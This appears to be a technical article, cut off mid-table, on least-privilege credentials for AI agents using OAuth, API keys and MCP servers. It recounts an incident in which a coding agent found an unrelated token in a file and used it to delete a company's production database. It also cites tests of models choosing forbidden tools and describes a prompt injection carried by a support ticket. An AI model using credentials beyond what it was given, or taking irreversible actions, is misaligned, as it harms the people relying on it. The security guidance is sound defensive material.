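# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents: who decides what an agent may do in an online service

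## How an agent gets permission to use an online service

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through software tools. It might search a mailbox, close a support ticket or change a line of code, usually in an online service that belongs to someone else. The service accepts commands from other software through an application programming interface (API). With each command, the agent sends a credential, a secret string that identifies the account or application behind the request and largely determines what the request may do. A developer can get a credential by copying a key from a settings page, or a person can grant one by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen. A credential can stay valid for minutes or for years.

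Four parties help determine what an agent may do in an online service. The operator builds or deploys the agent, writes its instructions and chooses its tools. The administrator manages an organisation's accounts at the service and controls which outside applications may connect to them. The user is the person in whose account the agent acts. The service defines the permissions that can be granted, so if it combines reading and closing tickets into one permission, nobody can grant either one alone.

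The operator and the administrator can be the same organisation. A hospital is both when its IT department writes an agent to sort requests in the hospital's own ticketing system, because the same staff choose the agent's tools and set the rules for employee accounts. The two are different organisations when a nurse at that hospital connects ChatGPT to a work mailbox. OpenAI is then the operator and chooses ChatGPT's tools, while the hospital is the administrator and sets mail rules that OpenAI cannot loosen. A private mail account has no administrator.

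*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), treats the user, the operator, the agent and the service's endpoint as separate principals. In access control, a principal is an entity whose authority a system has to represent and limit. The review separates them because their permissions differ. An operator may give an agent a tool that a particular user has no right to use, and a user may ask for something that the operator has ruled out. Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when it acts with more authority than the person who gave it the task.

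### API keys

An API key is a secret string that someone with access to the account, typically a developer or an administrator, creates in advance. That person sets the key's rights when creating it, allowing either everything the account can do or, if the service offers the choice, only part of it. The key then goes into the agent's configuration, and the service accepts it without showing a consent screen until it expires or someone deletes it. If twenty employees give the agent tasks, the agent uses the same key with the same rights for all of them.

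An API key usually works for whoever holds it. *Back to the Future*, an article on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a static key does not prove who is presenting it, and that keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST also describes API keys as broad and unscoped, which is true of many, though some services, such as Stripe and GitHub, let the creator of a key choose narrower rights. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right.

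### OAuth and the authorization-code flow

OAuth is a standard for giving one application limited access to an account at another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) presents version 2.0 as a replacement for giving an outside application the user's password. An application with the password can do whatever the user can do, and the user can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. OAuth instead gives each application its own credential, an access token, with a lifetime and one or more scopes. A scope is a named permission such as `tickets:read`. The authorization server asks for consent, issues tokens and defines the scope names. It may or may not be the same machine that holds the data.

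An agent that acts on behalf of a user usually gets a token through the authorization-code flow. For example, an employee might use this flow to connect an assistant to the company's ticketing service after the assistant's operator has registered it there.

1. The assistant sends the employee's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the assistant's identifier, the scopes it wants and a return address.
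2. The employee signs in at the authorization server, in many companies through the identity provider that handles staff sign-in for all services. The assistant never sees the password.
3. The authorization server shows a consent screen with the assistant's name and the requested scopes, and the employee allows or refuses the request.
4. If the employee allows it, the server sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
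5. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token in exchange. Because of this extra step the token itself does not pass through the browser.
6. The server may add a refresh token. When the access token expires, after an hour in the standard's own example, the assistant trades the refresh token for a new access token without involving the employee. The new token can have the same scopes or fewer.
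7. The assistant attaches the access token to each API call, and the service checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

The employee's click therefore creates a standing grant. An assistant that someone approved in March and then forgot about may still have a working connection in November, because it has used its refresh token to get a new access token every hour.

The permissions the assistant receives in step 5 may also differ from those it requested in step 1. Under section 3.3 of the standard, the authorization server may ignore some or all of the requested scopes, because of its own policy or the user's instructions. If the scopes it issues differ from those requested, it must tell the application which ones it issued. A service can use this rule to let users untick individual permissions, or to remove a scope that the employer forbids. Many consent screens offer no such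 choice, so the user must either accept the operator's whole list or go without the assistant.

The flow predates AI agents and has no special provisions for them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as an ordinary client application, and the consent flow as the main way for consumers to delegate authority to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, also builds on OAuth and adds rules for how a client chooses which scopes to request. OAuth's client-credentials grant involves no user; an application obtains a token on its own behalf under an arrangement made beforehand. An agent with such a token is in much the same position as one with an API key, though the token normally expires sooner.

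### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The standard rule for how much a credential should allow dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means that if a privilege is misused, there are fewer programs to investigate.

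Least privilege assumes that someone can say what a job requires. A developer can do this for an ordinary program because its calls are written in its code, but an agent chooses its calls as it works. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, and that it may discover it needs a file or a different tool only after reading an earlier result. Two ways of reaching the same goal can also need different permissions. For example, an agent preparing a report from company records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Permission to read the records does not determine whether the agent may disclose them.

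*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a GitHub example of how far an agent's permissions can exceed what a task needs. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token that carries the broad `repo` scope. This gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository open to the user. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository. A token restricted to reading that repository would be enough for this task, but the user's next task is to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that concerns a different repository.

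Faced with such a sequence, people tend to issue the broad token. They could issue a narrow one and have the agent request approval whenever it needs more access, but these requests wear out the person who has to approve them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been sound, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less powerful one would have been enough.

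Excess permission is older than AI agents. The same paper mentions an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) presents agents as an opportunity to narrow permissions. It argues that enterprises settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a permission set when the task is assigned, and the agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives. This seems right for the request to summarise one repository's issues, where the wording shows which permissions the agent needs. It is less convincing for the failing build, because nobody knows the cause yet.

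Standards bodies have not settled how an agent should get permission to use an online service. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the replies and still invites comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

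### Effective permission as an intersection

The scopes on a token are only one of the limits on an agent. Its effective permission, meaning what it can in fact do once every enforced limit applies, is an intersection of four sets:

E = G ∩ U ∩ A ∩ T

Each set contains operations on particular resources, such as closing ticket 4821.

- G is what the granted scopes cover. For an API key, it is the rights attached to the key.
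- U is what the user may do in the service.
- A is what the administrator's policy allows.
- T is what the operator's tools can do.

The symbol ∩ means that E contains only the operations that appear in every set. Any party can therefore remove an operation from E, and the others cannot restore it.

A broad scope does not expand the user's rights. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, scopes limit the application and do not determine what the user is authorised to do. An assistant with `tickets:read` can read only the tickets that its user can read, so it cannot read the payroll department's tickets if the user can't. Microsoft documents a version of this rule for applications that act for a signed-in user, and Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) defines effective permission as the overlap between what the agent, the user and the resource allow.

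But a term limits the agent only if some system enforces it. Okta, which sells identity software, including a fix for this problem, tested what happens when nothing enforces U. Its engineers built a salary server with three scopes: read one's own pay, read everyone's pay, and change pay. They then had an agent act for Charlie, a fictional engineer allowed to see only his own pay. In one configuration, they registered the agent as an ordinary service application, and the authorization server checked the request only against that application's rights. It issued a token for reading every salary and, on request, for changing them. In the other configuration, the authorization server also checked Charlie's rights and refused both requests. The token from the faulty configuration contained Charlie's name, so a salary server that looked up his rights on each call could still have refused the agent's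 requests, but Okta's server relied on the scopes.

The same thing happens with a shared API key. The service can identify the key but not the employee who requested the task, so U no longer limits the agent unless the operator's own software adds an equivalent check.

A token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, as *Overlaying Governance* notes, but people may later change jobs and administrators may change policies. If the service checks the user's rights on every call, a demotion takes effect at once, but if it checks only when it issues the token, the old rights remain until the token expires. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, and it requires any system that remembers the result of an earlier check to update that result when someone's authority changes.

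### Where the operator's limit stops

The service or its authorization server can enforce G, U and A. The operator's choice of tools is different, because it usually lives in the agent's own software. Suppose the operator gives an assistant a tool for reading tickets and none for closing them, while its token carries both scopes. Inside that software the model has no way to close a ticket. The ticketing service knows nothing of the tool list. It will accept a command to close a ticket from any program that presents the token, and for that program the limit is

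E = G ∩ U ∩ A

A token can end up in another program in several ways. It may leak from a log or a configuration file. An agent that can run its own code may find the token on the machine where it works and send a request directly. The tool server that holds the token may be hostile or compromised, and Parkinson and colleagues assume in their threat model that such a server can use the full scope of its credentials. The service cannot detect the difference in any of these cases. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes this a central criticism of the standard, because every action with a token looks to the server like any other action that the scope permits.

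Two measures can make T bind more tightly. NIST recommends tokens that work only with a cryptographic key held by the legitimate application, so someone who copies only the token cannot use it. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary keeps the credential and carries out approved operations for the agent, so the agent never has a token to misuse. Neither measure reduces what the token permits, so whoever controls the intermediary still has G ∩ U ∩ A.

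### An instruction is not a permission

Operators often try to limit an agent with a written instruction, such as "only read tickets, never close them". The instruction affects which actions the model is likely to choose, but it does not change the agent's permissions in the service.

Anthropic makes this distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program enforces permission rules, not the model. Text in a prompt or the project's instruction file affects what the model tries to do, but not what the program allows. A rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, while a rule against a particular command, such as one that deletes files, leaves the tool available and blocks the matching calls. Such rules belong to T.

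Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well written restrictions keep models from using forbidden tools. Uppala gave three models 200 tasks designed to draw them towards a tool outside their role. In one task, an analytics agent received a message from a supposed chief financial officer ordering it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Without any restriction, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In a third condition, a proxy, a program between the model and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, which guaranteed a rate of zero for all three models.

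The percentages can't be assumed to hold for current agents, because the models tested were small or older and the main test forced them to call a tool on every task. When Uppala let them decline, Haiku made no call on 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. A stronger model may almost always obey a written restriction. But the zero would hold even for a model that was trying to break the rule, as long as the proxy was its only route to the tools.

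### A worked example

An employee may read, comment on, close and delete tickets, and consents to an assistant having all four scopes. The administrator's policy bars outside applications from deleting anything. The assistant's operator gives it only one tool, which reads tickets.

| | Read | Comment | Close | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: scopes the user consented to | yes | yes | yes | yes |
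| U: the user's own rights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A: the administrator's policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| T: the operator's tools | yes | no | no | no |
| E inside the agent's software | yes | no | no | no |
| E with the same token elsewhere | yes | yes | yes | no |

Inside the agent's software, the token can be used only to read tickets. Anyone who uses it elsewhere can also comment on and close tickets, so a thief could close every ticket that the employee can close. Instructing the model never to close tickets would not change either set of permissions.

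An administrator's policy can prevent an agent from deleting data if the policy reaches the service. The authorization server might leave the delete scope out of the agent's token, or the service might refuse the call when it arrives. Only a check at the time of the call also blocks deletions made with tokens issued before the administrator adopted the policy.

The operator could have avoided the gap by requesting only `tickets:read`, because an assistant that only reads doesn't need the other three scopes. G would then have been {read}, and the stolen token could only have been used to read tickets.

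## The Railway token that deleted PocketOS's database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The database ran on Railway, a hosting service. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It used an API token that nobody had given it and that it had found in a file. PocketOS had created the token for managing domain names.

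PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the persistent disk on which a Railway service keeps its data. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found the token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway's API a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of a volume that held the production data. The API did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, and also erased the volume's backups.

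Sources disagree on the date, but Crane's post points to Friday 24 April. Writing on a Saturday, he dated the incident to "yesterday afternoon" and said a Railway announcement of 23 April came the day before it. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) also implies the 25th by calling Sunday the day after the incident.

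On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. By Sunday, as 6abc reported, Railway had restored it, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

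When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its earlier actions is weak evidence of what caused them. But this mistake is easy to make on Railway, because one volume can exist in several environments and the command the agent sent specifies only the volume. The agent also quoted a written rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. The rule, as quoted, is about git, the version-control program, and Railway had no way to enforce it.

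### Railway's four kinds of credential

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident. He lists the company's credentials from broadest to narrowest: account tokens, workspace tokens and project tokens, which are all API keys, and then OAuth.

| Credential | What it reaches | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
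| Account token | Everything its creator can do, in every workspace | Yes. The agent used one |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if issued for PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token for production | One environment of one project | Yes, by a user's report |
| Project token for staging | One environment of one project | It should not |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects the user picks, at viewer, member or admin level | Depends on the user's choices |

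An OAuth grant can allow far more than a project token, because a user can give an application admin rights over a whole workspace.

According to Abdelwahab, the token was an account token, with "the maximum access possible". Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses that point to a hosted service) through Railway's command-line program.

### What Crane and Railway each said about the token

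Crane wrote that Railway does not scope tokens "by operation, by environment, or by resource" and that every token is "effectively root". He also wrote that nothing in the token creation process warned him. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

The documentation supports Railway's position on environments and projects. A version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and says that a token not tied to a team can access all of its creator's resources. But Crane was right about operations, since neither that version nor Railway's current *Public API* lists a token that can manage domains but not delete volumes. A project token still allows a wide range of actions within its environment. Some other services also let a key's creator choose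 which operations it allows.

The two accounts hardly conflict on the missing warning. Abdelwahab concedes that a customer who took the easiest route through the process got a broader token than the job required. The current instructions show how this can happen. A customer who selects "No workspace" gets an account token, the broadest kind, although the label could easily suggest the opposite. Railway (2026) had also described the problem before the incident, when it launched its OAuth system in January. It explained that customers connecting an outside platform had until then needed to create a token by hand and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

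Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted a fully permission API token". PocketOS created the token and gave it to a command-line program for domain work, never to the agent, but Railway's API accepted the token from any program that sent it.

None of the four limits on effective permission prevented the deletion. The token covered everything the account could do, and the account could delete production data. Cursor could run shell commands, so its tools did not limit which requests it could send. Abdelwahab names two policies that administrators could switch on for ordinary members, one on public domains and one on network proxies, but neither concerns deletion. Crane could have restricted the token to one environment, but only Railway could have offered a token that worked only for domain operations.

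### Why the 48-hour delay did not apply

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but it covered only deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's web interface. In August 2025, Railway introduced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway put it in a queue and emailed the customer a link to restore it within that period. The API's `volumeDelete` command erased the volume immediately.

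Railway's staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer reported in *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and pointed to a warning in the documentation that the deletion was permanent.

Cooper later called the command a "legacy endpoint", but Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed it as the way for customers to delete a volume. Abdelwahab's explanation is that deployment scripts and automated build systems had always relied on the API to carry out an authenticated command immediately. That is a reason not to ask a script for confirmation, but a weaker reason to destroy the data immediately, since a script can continue while the service keeps a recoverable copy.

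After the incident, Railway extended its deletion delay to the API, which *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups, which, by Abdelwahab's account, the agent's command had made look unavailable in the dashboard. He promised to review how customers create tokens, but the current documentation still lists the same three kinds, and customers can't choose which operations a token allows.

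### What would have prevented the loss

**A project token for production** would probably not have prevented the deletion. The domains that PocketOS's customers used would normally point to production, so a token for managing them would have needed access to that environment. 0xsikipon reports in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a post on Railway's forum, that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes. The narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but not the production database.

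If the agent had used a project token for staging, Railway would probably have refused its deletion command, because such a token works only for requests to its own environment. But the deletion command did not name an environment, so Railway may have been unable to check it against the token. 0xsikipon gives this explanation for why project tokens fail to rename volumes, since the rename command does not name an environment either. Railway's page on managing volumes does not explain what happens when a staging token targets a volume that production shares. PocketOS would still have needed a second token to manage production domains, and the agent might have found that one.

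The agent could not have used this token if PocketOS had stored it somewhere the agent could not read. But a developer's machine may hold another credential just as powerful, the session saved when the developer logs in to Railway's command-line program. Railway's *CLI* documentation now lists a command for deleting volumes and an option that skips confirmation prompts, and an agent with a shell on that machine can use both without an API token. Railway recommends this login for coding agents that run on a user's machine. To prevent this, PocketOS would also have had to keep the session out of the agent's reach, for example by running the agent in a container without the developer's files.

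**Delayed deletion** would almost certainly have saved the data, even with the same token in the same file. Crane alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and would have had two days to restore the volume. PocketOS would still have gone offline, but for much less than a weekend. The delay would also have let antjanlaban, who picked the wrong volume, recover the data.

Delaying deletion doesn't change the agent's permissions, but it makes a mistaken deletion reversible if somebody notices in time. The API does not make noticing easy. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeating a deletion several times because the API reported success while the volume stayed visible. Railway had queued the volume for deletion and emailed a restoration link, but the success message did not mention the 48-hour delay. An agent that reads only the API's reply would not learn that it can still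 undo the deletion.

The delay also applies only when someone deletes a volume, not when someone wipes it, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. Railway's *Backups* says that wiping a volume also destroys its backups, so a customer who wants protection from an agent with broad rights needs a copy of the database that the agent's credentials can't reach.

A delay cannot undo the leak of a secret. The account token could perform any API action open to its owner, and the API also manages the variables in which customers store passwords and keys. If an agent printed those into a public log, restoring a volume would not repair the harm. In October 2026, attackers obtained variables from as many as 1.85% of workspaces after an internal Railway system accepted a stolen build credential for more than its intended purpose, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper,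 Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Narrow credentials matter most for actions that cannot be reversed, such as exposing secrets.

### Does a fixed list of tools stop an agent going rogue?

Railway also responded by steering agents away from the raw API and towards its MCP server, which offers them predefined tools. Abdelwahab wrote that because of this, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is much too strong a claim. He also described short-lived tokens and a consent step in which the user picks the workspaces and projects, and these measures do narrow the credential.

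A fixed list of tools blocks only the actions it leaves out. Railway's current list has about 60 tools, including ones that delete a database backup, reset a database password and drop an index. The list also changes, and an earlier version of the Railway page had no database tools. One tool, `railway-agent`, passes a request in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent, so its possible effects depend on what that second agent can do. Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent stages destructive operations for the user to review. But another tool, `accept-deploy`, commits staged changes, which can include removing a database.

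Railway labels `accept-deploy` as destructive, and client programs that support this label show the user a confirmation prompt before running the tool. The safeguard therefore depends on which client the agent runs in. A different version of the server, which runs on the user's own machine, has a tool for removing volumes. It returns a preview and then requires the value `confirm: true`, which an agent can supply unless its client stops it. Crane had asked for a stricter confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own.

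The default way of connecting has also moved away from the arrangement Abdelwahab described. It now reuses the developer's command-line login, without a separate consent screen for choosing projects. The server rejects project tokens, the narrowest API keys Railway issues, on the grounds that billing and audit records need a user's identity.

Even a list of harmless tools would restrict the agent only while it used the server. In the PocketOS incident, the agent had a shell, found a credential and wrote its own request. Connecting the agent to Railway's MCP server would not have removed the shell or the file containing the token. Railway's security advice for the server is more cautious than Abdelwahab's claim. Railway tells customers to review destructive actions before approving them and, where possible, to use the server only with non-critical environments.

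## Restricted and read-only keys at Stripe, GitHub and Supabase

Railway offers no key that can manage domains but not volumes, so PocketOS could not have created one. Stripe (payments), GitHub (code hosting) and Supabase (database hosting) all let customers limit what an agent can do. With Stripe's restricted keys and GitHub's fine-grained tokens, the limits are part of the credential, so the service refuses a forbidden call whichever program sends it. The read-only modes of GitHub's and Supabase's MCP servers are settings on a connection, and the credential behind the connection can often do more.

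### Stripe's restricted keys

A new Stripe account comes with a secret key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person or agent with this key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts. The creator of a restricted key instead chooses None, Read or Write access for each type of resource, such as customers, disputes or invoices. The default is None, and Write includes Read. Stripe recommends restricted keys, "especially when giving a key to an AI agent".

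A user creates the key in Stripe's dashboard and confirms it with a second authentication factor. No colleague has to approve the permissions. Stripe's API then rejects any request that the key does not cover. This limit is part of G, the rights attached to the credential, and it still applies if someone steals the key.

Stripe's permissions apply to types of record, not to individual records, so a key that can read one customer's invoices can read every customer's. Stripe also decides which actions each permission covers. In its *API permissions reference*, sending an invoice requires `invoice_write`, which also covers collecting payment on it and voiding it, so nobody can create a key that only sends invoices.

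### GitHub's fine-grained tokens

GitHub has two kinds of personal access token. A classic token, like the one with the broad `repo` scope in the earlier example, can reach every repository that its owner can. For a fine-grained token, the user chooses one account or organisation, the repositories within it, an expiry date and a list of permissions, such as reading issues or writing pull requests. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, neither kind can do more than its owner can, and both lose access to a resource when the owner does. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, and the user cannot remove that permission.

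By default, an owner of a GitHub organisation must approve each fine-grained token that a member creates for it, and until then the token can read only public resources. GitHub emails the owners a daily list of tokens awaiting approval (GitHub's *Managing requests for personal access tokens in your organization*). Tokens that owners create don't need approval. A company that groups several organisations under one enterprise account can require approval in all of them or prevent any of them from requiring it (GitHub's *Enforcing policies for personal access tokens in your enterprise*).

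But approval applies only to fine-grained tokens. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* notes that organisations allow classic tokens by default, and that these need no approval. An employee whose narrow token is waiting for approval can therefore create a broad classic token and start work at once. To control these credentials, an administrator has to block classic tokens as well. The default 366-day limit on lifetimes also applies only to fine-grained tokens, so classic tokens need not expire at all.

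### Read-only mode on GitHub's MCP server

GitHub's MCP server gives an agent tools for working with repositories, issues and pull requests. Whoever configures the connection can switch on a read-only mode, either with an option when starting the server or, for the version GitHub hosts, with a header in the client's configuration. The server then offers only tools that read, even if the configuration lists a writing tool by name (GitHub, 2026). Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* reproduces the source code, in which each tool has a label called `ReadOnlyHint` and the server leaves out any tool whose label is not set to true.

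The filter is part of the operator's tools (T), so it does not limit requests sent directly to GitHub's API. Anyone who can edit the client's configuration can also remove the setting. These gaps matter more because the server's recommended minimum scopes start with `repo`, which lets a classic token write code.

If an agent has a fine-grained token with only read permissions, it sees all the tools, including ones it cannot use, and the API refuses the forbidden calls, as GitHub (2026) explained when it updated the MCP server in January. It makes sense to use both the token and the server's read-only mode. The read-only mode spares the agent some failed attempts, and the token keeps the limit in place outside the MCP server.

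### Supabase's read-only and single-project options

Supabase hosts databases that run on Postgres, an open-source database system, and groups them into projects. Its MCP server has a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database commands the agent writes. The person who configures the connection can narrow it by adding two options to the server's web address. Supabase recommends both:

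- `project_ref` restricts the server to one project and removes the tools for managing the account. Without it, the server can reach every project in the organisation.
- `read_only=true` runs the agent's SQL as a Postgres user that cannot write. It also disables other tools that make changes, such as those that deploy functions or delete database branches.

In read-only mode, Postgres itself refuses writes, which is more reliable than having the MCP server inspect each command for changes. But the MCP server still selects the Postgres user, based on a URL in the client's configuration. Anyone who deletes `read_only=true` from that URL regains write access under the same login. The underlying credential can also be broad. Supabase tells developers who register an OAuth application by hand to grant it write access to every available scope, because the MCP server requires them all.

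Supabase began introducing scoped personal access tokens on 10 August 2026. Until then, a token could do anything its owner's account could. A scoped token can be limited to, for example, reading one project's database and logs, with no access to billing, according to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*. At first, scoped tokens did not work with the MCP server, and Supabase told customers who needed the server to create a full-access token. Its current instructions for automated builds call for a token "with the necessary scopes", which suggests that scoped tokens now work with the server.

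A developer can also let an agent query the database without the MCP server. Supabase has an API endpoint, still in beta, that runs a query as `supabase_read_only_user` and requires only the `database_read` permission. If the agent's token has only that permission, for one project, Supabase enforces the limit on every program that uses the token.

| Control | What it narrows | Who sets it | Who can veto the access | What enforces it |
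|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe restricted key | Resource types, at none, read or write | The key's creator | No approval step | Stripe's API |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Repositories, permissions and lifetime | The user | Organisation or enterprise owners | GitHub's API |
| GitHub MCP read-only mode | The tools on offer | Whoever configures the client | Owners can refuse the token | The MCP server |
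| Supabase `read_only` | SQL commands and tools | Whoever configures the client | No approval step | Postgres for SQL, the MCP server for other tools |
| Supabase `project_ref` | The projects within reach | Whoever configures the client | No approval step | The MCP server |

A read scope also restricts a client only if the service enforces it correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026) records a flaw in mcp-memory-service, a program that stores memories for AI applications. Before version 10.65.3, one of its endpoints checked only for the read scope before running any tool the client named, including tools that wrote and deleted, so a client with a read-only token could erase the memories.

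### What read-only access still allows

If the service's permission check works, the service will refuse any request made with a read-only credential to change the data that credential covers. The agent may still be able to cause changes elsewhere, and it may be able to use some of what it reads to do so.

Stored secrets are the clearest example of how read access can let an agent make changes. Stripe lets apps on its platform store secrets, and the `secret_read` permission covers the calls that list and find them. If an agent's key can retrieve the password to an accounting system, the agent can alter the accounts without any write permission at Stripe. Read access to a repository where a developer once saved a key, or to a database table that holds customers' access tokens, carries the same risk. The intruders at Vercel, the hosting company discussed in the next section, read secrets of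 this kind.

The formula for effective permission describes one credential at a time. An agent's full reach, R, is the union of what it can do with every credential it holds or can read:

R = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

The symbol ∪ means that R contains every operation found in at least one of the sets. If E₁ is read-only but includes reading the second credential, the agent also gains the operations in E₂, including any that write data.

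Read-only access may not stop an agent from leaking personal data through a second tool. Supabase gives an example of prompt injection in which a customer writes a support ticket containing an instruction to read a sensitive table and insert its contents as a reply. When a member of staff asks an agent to look at the ticket, the agent may follow the instruction as if the staff member had given it. In read-only mode, Postgres would block the reply, so the attacker could not collect the data from the ticket. But the agent could still read the table and, if it can also send email, mail the contents to the attacker. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can send data out in the address it requests.

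Microsoft points out that an agent's access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk at each connection but be much riskier in combination. The database receives a permitted query and the mail service receives a permitted message, so both accept. The operator can remove the sending tool or block the agent's access to the sensitive columns. Other measures only make an attack less likely. Supabase surrounds query results with text that discourages the model from obeying commands in them, but concedes that this is not foolproof. GitHub's MCP server has a "lockdown mode" that hides issues and comments in public repositories from authors who cannot push code there, which gives strangers fewer ways to reach the agent.

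Some requests that read data also have side effects. Supabase normally allows 120 requests a minute for each endpoint in a project, but only 30 for log queries. According to Supabase's *Management API*, all of a user's personal access tokens share this allowance. If an agent queries the logs 30 times in ten seconds, it therefore blocks the same user's monitoring script from those logs for the rest of the minute, even if the script has its own token. In Postgres, a query that appears to only read data can call a stored function. A function marked `security definer` runs with its owner's rights, so it may change data that the agent's role cannot, unless the transaction is read-only.

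The type of web request is also an unreliable guide to the permission it needs. Stripe suggests treating GET requests as reads and POST and DELETE requests as writes, but its reference has exceptions. For example, previewing an invoice uses POST but needs only `invoice_read`, because it changes nothing. Supabase's read-only query endpoint also uses POST. Someone who grants write permission for every POST request will sometimes grant too much.

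Finally, a database role may read more than the person using it should see. Postgres's Row Level Security limits which rows of a table a role can read. A shop might use it so that each customer sees only their own orders. Supabase's *Postgres Roles* lists two roles that bypass these rules: `service_role`, which is meant for elevated access, and `supabase_etl_admin`, which copies data to other systems and can read everything. A reporting agent using the second role could read every customer's orders, whoever had asked the question, though the role might seem a reasonable choice because it has little power to write. As with a shared API key, U would no longer limit the agent.

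In its description of the read-only query endpoint, Supabase doesn't specify whether row-level rules apply. A developer can check the `rolbypassrls` column for `supabase_read_only_user` in the Postgres view `pg_roles`, which shows whether the role skips those rules. A role made for the agent is safer. Supabase advises creating a separate database user for each outside service, and Postgres can give that user permission to read a single table or view. For people who need a role only briefly, Supabase's *Feature Preview* describes temporary access lasting from minutes to 90 days.

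### Issuing a key for an agent that summarises unpaid invoices

Suppose a company bills its customers through Stripe and wants an agent to summarise the unpaid invoices every morning for the accounts team. The company is both operator and administrator. The first two calls below are enough for this task, but the agent might also try the others.

| Call | What it does | Permission | Grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
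| `GET /v1/invoices` | Lists invoices | `invoice_read` | Yes |
| `GET /v1/invoices/{id}/lines` | Shows what an invoice charges for | `invoice_read` | Yes |
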